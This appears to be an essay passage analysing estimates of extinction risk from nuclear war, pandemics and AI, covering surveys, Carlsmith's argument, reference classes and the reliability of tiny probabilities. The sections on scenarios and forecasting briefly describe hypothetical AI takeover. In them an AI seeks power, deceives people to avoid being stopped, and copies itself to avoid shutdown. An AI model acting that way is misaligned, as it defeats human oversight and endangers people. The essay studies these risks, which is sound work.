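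The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and modern conditions may have increased some. Air travel could carry a natural disease to populations it could not have reached before, and a government could mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack. But the old record still limits how large these risks could plausibly be. For a natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 today, modern conditions would need to have multiplied natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest bound.

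### Nuclear war

The survival formula is little help in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons. People have lived with them for 81 years, and if the risk of extinction were 2.8% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 1 in 10. All the estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war in this debate are far below 2.8% a year, so survival since 1945 can't show which of them is right.

Researchers have to reason through the steps instead. Blast and radiation would not reach everyone. The main route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Climate modellers disagree about how bad this would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that much less soot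 would form and spread.

Five billion deaths would still leave more than three billion people. The step from mass death to extinction is the least understood, and there are reasons to think that mass death would not easily lead to extinction. Harvests would not fail equally everywhere. In Xia and colleagues' model, Australia's production of major crops and sea fish is higher than normal in the second year of a nuclear winter. Grilo points out that unequal access to food would cause terrible suffering but also make extinction less likely. If everyone received 1,000 calories a day, less than a resting body needs, everyone would starve, whereas unequal shares would keep some people alive.

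*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (Grilo, 2024) estimates the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 5.5 in 10 billion a year. This is the product of three estimates: a 1.31% yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, based on a forecasting site; a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world with too little food; and a one in a million chance of extinction if that happens.

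Grilo's one in a million comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and has little to do with famine. A commenter objects that this lifespan gives the yearly risk for a species in ordinary times, when the risk in a world short of food could be far higher. Grilo answers that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and would be in a comparable position only during such a famine. That answer relies on a guess about how much safer humans are, and other people estimate a higher risk. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a study of nuclear winter, put the chance of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, although that is more soot than Grilo's famine requires. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* quotes the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on a worse disaster, in which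 90% of people die, infrastructure suffers major damage and the climate changes severely. She calls extinction "very unlikely" even then, by which she means between 1% and 10%. So two people who both consider extinction very unlikely after a nuclear war can give probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

### Extrapolating from past wars

Grilo averages the figure of 5.5 in 10 billion with a much lower one from the history of war, using the geometric mean (the square root of the product), and gets about 6 in a trillion a year. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 per century is equivalent to about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 1.7 million times Grilo's.

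The lower figure comes from *Can a war cause human extinction*, in which Grilo uses data on combatants' deaths from 1816 to 2014. He expresses each year's deaths as a share of the world's population, takes the worst tenth of the years and fits 111 types of statistical curve to them. He then extends each curve to the point where everyone dies, assuming civilians make up half of all deaths. The 100 best-fitting curves give a median risk of 6.4 in 100 trillion a year.

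The curves fit the recorded wars about equally well but give very different probabilities for wars much larger than those. Grilo estimates that the worst year of war since 1816 killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction within a year would take more than 300 times that share. Of the curves he fitted, 102 match the data almost perfectly, and their estimates of the yearly extinction risk run from zero to 15.7%. The highest are absurd, since at 15.7% a year humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. But a power law, a type of curve that researchers often use for wars, gives 0.0122% a year, which is compatible with two centuries of survival and about two billion times Grilo's median. Grilo replies that a power law must fail eventually, because it gives some probability to a war that kills more people than exist. That is a good reason to expect the true probabilities to drop below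 a power law for large enough wars, but it doesn't show how large those wars would have to be.

Stephen Clare, whose higher estimate prompted the analysis, accepts that his own figure was too high but thinks Grilo has overcorrected. About a third of the data come from before 1900, when nobody could fight a war across several continents with modern weapons. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, Grilo (2024) runs a similar analysis on deaths between 1400 and 2000. The longer record contains many more wars but still no nuclear exchange, so using it does little to address Clare's objection.

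Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, considers applying the same method to asteroids. Hardly anyone has died from an asteroid in the past 200 years, so extrapolating from those deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people seem almost impossible, yet craters and sky surveys show that such impacts do occur, though rarely. Grilo replies that the extrapolation for war is much shorter, because war deaths have come within a factor of a few hundred of extinction, while asteroid deaths have never come within a factor of ten million. He adds that Salotti's model also gives a tiny extinction risk for asteroids. His first point is fair, but the length of the extrapolation is only part of the problem. Past asteroid deaths are misleading because the sample doesn't include the kind of asteroid that is dangerous, and it may likewise not include any war comparable to one fought with thousands of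 nuclear warheads. Astronomers can correct the error for asteroids by surveying the sky, but there is no comparable way to correct it for nuclear war.

### Pandemics

The survival bound applies to natural pandemics, with the allowance for modern travel. History also suggests that it is hard for a disease to kill everyone. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, one of the worst losses on record, and still left survivors.

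Engineered pathogens differ from natural ones because a designer could aim for a combination of traits that natural diseases rarely have, such as a long period without symptoms followed by a high death rate. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan wanted to cause mass death with disease and tried to make a weapon from anthrax.

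Nobody has data on how often people release engineered pathogens or on what share of releases would leave no survivors, so estimates of the extinction risk come from judgement. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is about 260 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2100, once both cover the same 78 years.

### One estimate for AI, many ratios

The table shows how these disagreements affect the comparison with AI. Every row uses the superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38% by 2100, and only the estimate for war changes. Yearly and century-long figures are converted to the same 78-year period by assuming a constant rate, which extends Grilo's estimates past 2050, the date he had in mind.

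| Estimate for war | Probability over 78 years | AI's 0.38% divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Power law fitted to past wars | 1 in 106 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament | 1 in 180 | 0.7 |
| Ord, nuclear war | 1 in 1,280 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 1 in 1,350 | 5 |
| Grilo, three-step calculation | 1 in 23 million | 88,000 |
| Grilo, final estimate | 1 in 2.2 billion | 8.2 million |
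| Grilo, past war deaths alone | 1 in 200 billion | 770 million |

The ratio of AI risk to other risks changes by nine orders of magnitude without any new information about AI. Ord and the superforecasters almost agree about nuclear war, although his figure covers existential catastrophe and theirs covers only extinction. For asteroids, Ord's figure would give a ratio of about 4,900, and Salotti's would give 2.2 billion. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' figure gives a ratio of 38, but Ord's would give 0.15, making pathogens a greater danger than AI.

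Grilo estimates that AI risk is about 1.7 million times nuclear risk, but this ratio depends on estimating the two risks differently. For AI, he starts from the lifespan of mammal species, because he thinks advanced AI resembles a new competing species, and then raises the risk tenfold, while for nuclear war he starts from past war deaths. If he had also started from species lifespan for nuclear war and averaged the result with his three-step calculation, the ratio would have been about 425.

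Of the risks compared with AI, the risk from natural causes has the best-supported estimate. If the estimate of 0.38% for AI is right, the strictest survival bound makes AI at least 42 times as dangerous as all natural causes together. The bound of 1 in 87,000 a year makes it at least 4 times as dangerous. The nearly certain bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, allows a ratio as low as 0.7, so it doesn't quite establish that AI is more dangerous. Ratios in the thousands or billions for a single natural hazard also depend on a judgement about who would survive it. For nuclear war and engineered pathogens, the ratio depends mostly on that judgement, and we can't yet tell from past disasters whether 5 or 8 million is closer to the truth.

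## Where the figures for AI come from

No AI system has come close to killing everyone, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. Researchers have tried four other methods: asking AI experts for their guesses, splitting an argument for danger into steps and multiplying the probabilities, looking for past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and working out in detail how AI could kill everyone. Most of the resulting numbers are for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

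### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, for which the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 replies. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

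The organisers gave the remaining respondents one of two variants, chosen at random. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking about human inability to control advanced AI, instead of AI advances in general, raised it to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups should not differ in this direction. Perhaps naming a specific failure made catastrophe easier to imagine. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object more generally to how the questions were framed.

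The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

| Year of survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Median for extinction or a comparable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
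| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

(The 2016 figure answers a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.)

The doubling overstates the change in opinion. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across all three wordings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by a different team, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, so the series doesn't show a steady rise either.

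*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) records that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 took part. The share who reply has since halved. With nine in ten not replying, the respondents' median could be far from the whole field's if people who worry about AI were much more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt that this was so in 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

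That comparison makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the result. But it also means that people who had discussed the subject at most a few times gave much the same answer as everyone else. Many of them may simply say 5% for something they think is unlikely but aren't prepared to rule out.

The other difficulty is that expertise in AI covers only part of the question. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about how present systems work and where they fail, but the risk of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, whether anyone could contain a system that had escaped control, and how hard it is to kill the last survivors. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that expertise could bias answers either way. Researchers may see technical difficulties that outsiders miss, but people who thought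 the field very dangerous may have chosen another career.

Even on questions closer to their own work, researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the definitions alone hardly explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of researchers who are optimistic about AI's capabilities.

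Grace concedes that the forecasts are probably not reliable and should count as rough estimates, but she defends using them to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey does not show that such risks are what researchers worry about most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest concern. AI Impacts says this second survey had a response rate of just 4%. Its result is still compatible with a median forecast of 5% or 10%, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and worry more about misuse or misinformation, which are already happening.

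We also can't tell from the survey how much of the 5% is for extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. If a fifth of the median were for literal extinction, the figure would be 1% instead of 5%, or 2% instead of 10% on the 2024 results.

The estimates that reach the news are often much higher. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving's figure comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees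 through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Who is asked can have a very large effect on the estimates. When Kestin and Soares put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median answer before the talk began was between 40% and 60%. Their version also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

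### Multiplying the steps of an argument

A survey answer gives a number without the reasoning behind it. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, written in 2021, does the reverse. He split the argument for danger into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. If all six hold, the result is an existential catastrophe, so its probability is the product:

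P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The middle column of the table gives his numbers. The columns on either side show the results when every number is 20 percentage points lower or higher, capped at 99%.

| Claim | 20 points lower | Carlsmith | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 45% | 65% | 85% |
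| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| They end up permanently disempowering almost all of humanity | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 99% |
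| **Product** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **25%** |

On most lines, the three forecasters differ no more than reasonable people might on an uncertain question. But the highest product is 70 times the lowest, because differences in the same direction compound when the numbers are multiplied. Halving all six of Carlsmith's numbers, for example, would reduce the product by a factor of 64, to 0.08%.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Raising just the two 40% steps to 56% each would roughly double the product.

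Some people who consider AI very dangerous think this method makes the risk look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People seldom give a step 99%, even when they should, because it feels overconfident. So splitting an argument into enough steps can make almost any conclusion look improbable. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. People also tend to judge each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If two events each have a 50% chance but always occur together, the chance of both is 50%, but a forecaster who ignores the connection will multiply and get 25%.

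Carlsmith's method already allows for such connections, provided that he estimated each probability on the assumption he intended. It does less to correct for the reluctance to give probabilities near 100%. One check is to list what would have to go right instead. Perhaps six things must happen: researchers find a way to make advanced AI safe, leading companies adopt it, their competitors do too, nobody steals and alters a system, the method keeps working as systems improve, and governments stop anyone who refuses to use it. At 80% each, the chance that all six go right is 26%, so the chance that something goes wrong is 74%. The same cautious 80% therefore makes danger look improbable when applied to what must go wrong, and probable when applied to what must go right. But 74% is no more trustworthy as an estimate of catastrophe, because a single failure on the second list need not be fatal.

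Carlsmith's estimate covers only one type of scenario, and only until 2070, as a commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* notes. It excludes, for instance, people deliberately using AI to make a pathogen. If the excluded routes had an independent 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 8%.

As an estimate of extinction risk, Carlsmith's figure of about 5% errs in the opposite direction. It is too high, because his chain stops at disempowerment. A seventh step would give the probability that disempowered humans all die. If that were 50%, the risk of extinction would be about 2.6%. If it were 5%, the risk would be 0.26%, a little below the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. Someone can therefore accept all his numbers and still think extinction from AI is improbable.

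Splitting the argument into steps is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling the overall probability. Two people whose overall estimates are 0.4% and 25% may find that they differ mainly about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and can then discuss the evidence on that point.

### Reference classes

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar cases, and adjust it for what is different about the case they are forecasting. They disagree about which cases are similar to AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several candidates and calculates what each would suggest about the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years.

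| Reference class | What he measures | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
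| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He regards these as starting points and says anyone using them should adjust them for other evidence.

The figure for inventions shows how much work the assumptions do. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the next one can't. He therefore uses a standard statistical correction, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is:

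0.5 / (n + 1)

If *n* is 81, this gives 0.61%, the bottom of his range, and if *n* is about 7, it gives about 6.3%, the top. Historians could count either number of threatening inventions, depending on whether they list individual inventions or broad categories. Two historians who agree about what happened could therefore produce estimates that differ tenfold.

Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because one side can cite asteroids and the other mammoths, which leaves them arguing from intuition again. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is informative to see which class a high or low estimate relies on. His own results become much more worrying as one gives more weight to what humans have done to other animals.

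Vasco Grilo also starts from animal extinctions, and his estimate is one of the lowest in the debate. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 per decade. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction from all causes at about 1 in 10 million per decade. This is a hundredth of the mammal rate, so his estimate also depends on the judgement that humans are, in ordinary times, far safer than other mammals. Over fifty years, his rate gives a risk of 1 in 2 million. The last row of the table, which also draws on animal extinctions but considers the arrival of a more intelligent species, gives about 1 in 15, more than 100,000 times as high.

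The difference depends on whether the coming decades are treated as typical. A mammal species typically lasts a million years, and most of those years passed without the arrival of a more intelligent competitor. If advanced AI is comparable to such a competitor, averaging over those years will understate the danger, much as a person's average risk of drowning understates the risk of swimming in a storm. For this reason, Grilo applied a tenfold increase in 2024, which gave a risk from AI of about 1 in 10,000 over a decade. That is 1,000 times his later figure for all causes combined.

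But the comparison with a new species is also weak in places. Humans wiped out many large animals by hunting them and taking over their land, and those animals could not understand what was happening or negotiate. People design and test AI systems and can refuse to use them. AI systems also don't need the same food as people. However, an AI system with its own goals could look for ways round human defences, which an asteroid can't do. Freitas-Groff lists this as a reason to expect AI to be more damaging than the accidental threats in his first row. How dangerous AI is depends almost entirely on whether it is more like a tool or a rival species, so a reference class can't give an independent answer.

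### Scenarios

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer published a report on extinction from AI, the research behind his essay on the subject. The team tried to refute the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes. They could not describe a case in which AI would definitely kill everyone, but they also could not rule out extinction for at least one of the routes.

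The main obstacle to extinction was human resilience. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive, far more than enough to restart a population if they could find one another and feed themselves. The RAND team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, control important physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people well enough to avoid being stopped.

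In a 2025 paper, the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman classify ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They present their examples as possibilities that people can work to avoid and do not claim that any is inevitable.

A detailed scenario can answer the common question of how software could hurt anybody. It can also show that extinction is possible, if each step is within the laws of physics and the abilities that AI might acquire, but it can't show that extinction is likely. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to happen. The total risk also includes every possible route to extinction, even those that nobody has described. Adding up the scenarios in a paper would understate that risk if some routes were missing and overstate it if the same disaster were counted twice. It would also require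 a probability for each scenario, which a description alone doesn't provide.

The RAND result is open to a similar objection. Researchers may have failed to find a reliable way of killing everyone because there is none, or because they missed one that a much more capable system would find. An amateur who can't see how a grandmaster will win should still expect to lose. But checkmate is known to be possible in chess, while there may be no way to kill eight billion scattered people. The RAND findings are most useful as evidence about the step missing from Carlsmith's chain, because they suggest that extinction is considerably harder to bring about than disempowerment.

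### Why informed people still disagree

A long discussion should reduce the disagreement if it came from ignorance or haste. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

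The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than most, covering extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below a trillion dollars. Little of the change in estimates came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the increased attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI.

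The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They also didn't differ mainly about the next few years. The organisers had them look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

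They disagreed more about what would happen after 2030, including how soon AI will far surpass people in every field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard for it, and how well society would respond. Their views on these questions rested on different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a claim as drastic as extinction within 80 years needs very strong evidence. The concerned participants started from the record of humans and other large mammals, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, like Carlsmith's.

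The sceptics and the concerned participants were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader range of harms, including the population falling by half or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. So part of the gap between their estimates for 2100 is about timing and severity, and someone who gives a very low probability of extinction this century does not necessarily think AI is harmless.

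The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But its results make it seem unlikely that one more round of argument would bring the estimates together.

### Estimates from language models

Julian Kauk of the University of Jena put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting each model offered (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

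Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. They should therefore not be counted as 241 further expert opinions. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably contain the AI Impacts surveys and many articles about them. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If 241 people had all read the same article, their agreement would mostly be evidence of what the article contained, and the models' close agreement is likewise a reason to give the result less weight.

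Two findings are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses barely changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. However, price is only a rough guide to ability, and a more capable model may have absorbed more of what worried experts have written. Kauk suggests a better test, in which published estimates are withheld from a model's training to see whether it still arrives at a similar figure. Until someone runs that test, the 10% figure adds almost no evidence beyond the human estimates it probably derives from.

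### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay mentioned at the start, reject these numbers as a basis for policy. They argue that an estimate from past frequencies needs a suitable reference class, which AI lacks. An estimate from theory needs something like the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, and no such theory describes how AI will develop or how society will react. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed in figures. In their view, the good records that lead people to defer to forecasters come from short-term questions with plenty of precedents and don't carry over to extinction.

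The instability of the survey medians, of Carlsmith's product and of the reference classes supports them.

Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing. "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future", she writes, and the considered guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if nobody has stated a number.

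The reply is sound, but the decision implies only that the risk is on one side of a threshold. It gives no reason to think that the guess is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept the reply for many policies, since they recommend measures that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Better security at AI companies is a plausible example. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study took a similar position, writing that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

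Their advice works less well for expensive measures, such as halting the development of the most capable systems for several years. Many people would accept a halt if the risk were 20%, but hardly anyone would if it were 1 in 10 million. A government has to either allow the development or stop it, so it has to judge which of those numbers is nearer the truth.

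## How far a very small estimate can be trusted

An estimate of 1 in 10 million usually comes from an argument, and far more than one argument in 10 million contains a mistake. The chance that the reasoning is wrong can therefore matter more than the estimate itself. A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust even without a strong argument, but a record is very hard to build on events that almost never happen.

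### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when A is true or when A is false, so its probability is the sum of those two cases. The probability of each case is the chance of being in it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe there:

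P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report provides only P(X | A), where the vertical bar means "given". This is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Its writers can guard against a mistake in one step by adding a second argument for the same point, but no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose a reader sees an argument that a risk is 1 in a million. She is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it were not. Her overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about 100 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Her estimate would still be about 1 in 10,000 if the argument were that the risk is 1 in a billion, or that the catastrophe is impossible.

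A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Editors retract papers only for serious errors that someone notices, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

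Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another was written for metric.

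### The collider case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more strangelets. The standard reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived.

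The reply has a weakness, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass through without reacting, while one from a head-on collision in the machine could be slow. A group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in empty space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy the stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often strangelets can do this. The physicists concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

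Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the risk the argument was meant to establish. The safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that it didn't account for survivorship bias, which affects the Earth's record of survival just as it affects humanity's. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

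The episode gives some support to both sides. Experts had relied on a flawed argument about the end of the world, so P(not A), the probability that the argument was flawed, was not negligible. But correcting the argument did not change its conclusion, which illustrates that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, may also be very low.

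The Large Hadron Collider in Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes, and its safety study gave three arguments against it. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made by the collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and known physics suggests they can't. Even if they could, any able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, which would have a probability of 1 in a million if each had an independent 1% chance of failing. That figure would be too low if the arguments shared a mistaken assumption.

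Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but that would also be the likely outcome if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

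### Whether the correction can inflate any risk

The corrected estimate is only as good as the guess about how large the risk is if the argument is wrong. In the example above, that guess was 1%, and nothing justified it. With the same two guesses, anyone could turn any proof of safety into a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If the reader had instead guessed that this risk was 1 in a million, the possibility of error would not have changed her estimate.

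Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this would end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own paper could be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take a report's estimate of 1 in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the method is right to raise it to 1 in a million, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure. But this defence uses the kind of averaging that a critic would question, and it assumes that the corrected figure of 1 in a million was reasonable.

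A better reply is that a person can't choose the remaining risk freely, because it has to fit her other beliefs. It is how likely she would think the danger was if she had never heard the argument, or had just learned that it was mistaken. If she gave every new technology a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, she would have to believe that 100,000 of them would almost certainly have done so by now. For something that closely resembles thousands of harmless things, the remaining risk must therefore be far below 1%. For AI, the estimate depends on the disputed question of which reference class to use.

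Another objection, that uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it, applies to moderate estimates but not to very small ones. Correcting a mistake in an estimate of 1 in a million could lower it by at most 1 in a million, but could raise it by 10,000 times that amount, or 1 percentage point.

This problem is less serious for estimates of asteroid impacts. The theory of gravity has passed many tests, and astronomers can check their models against small impacts, which happen much more often than large ones. Craters on the Moon and surveys of the sky also provide partly independent evidence of how often impacts happen.

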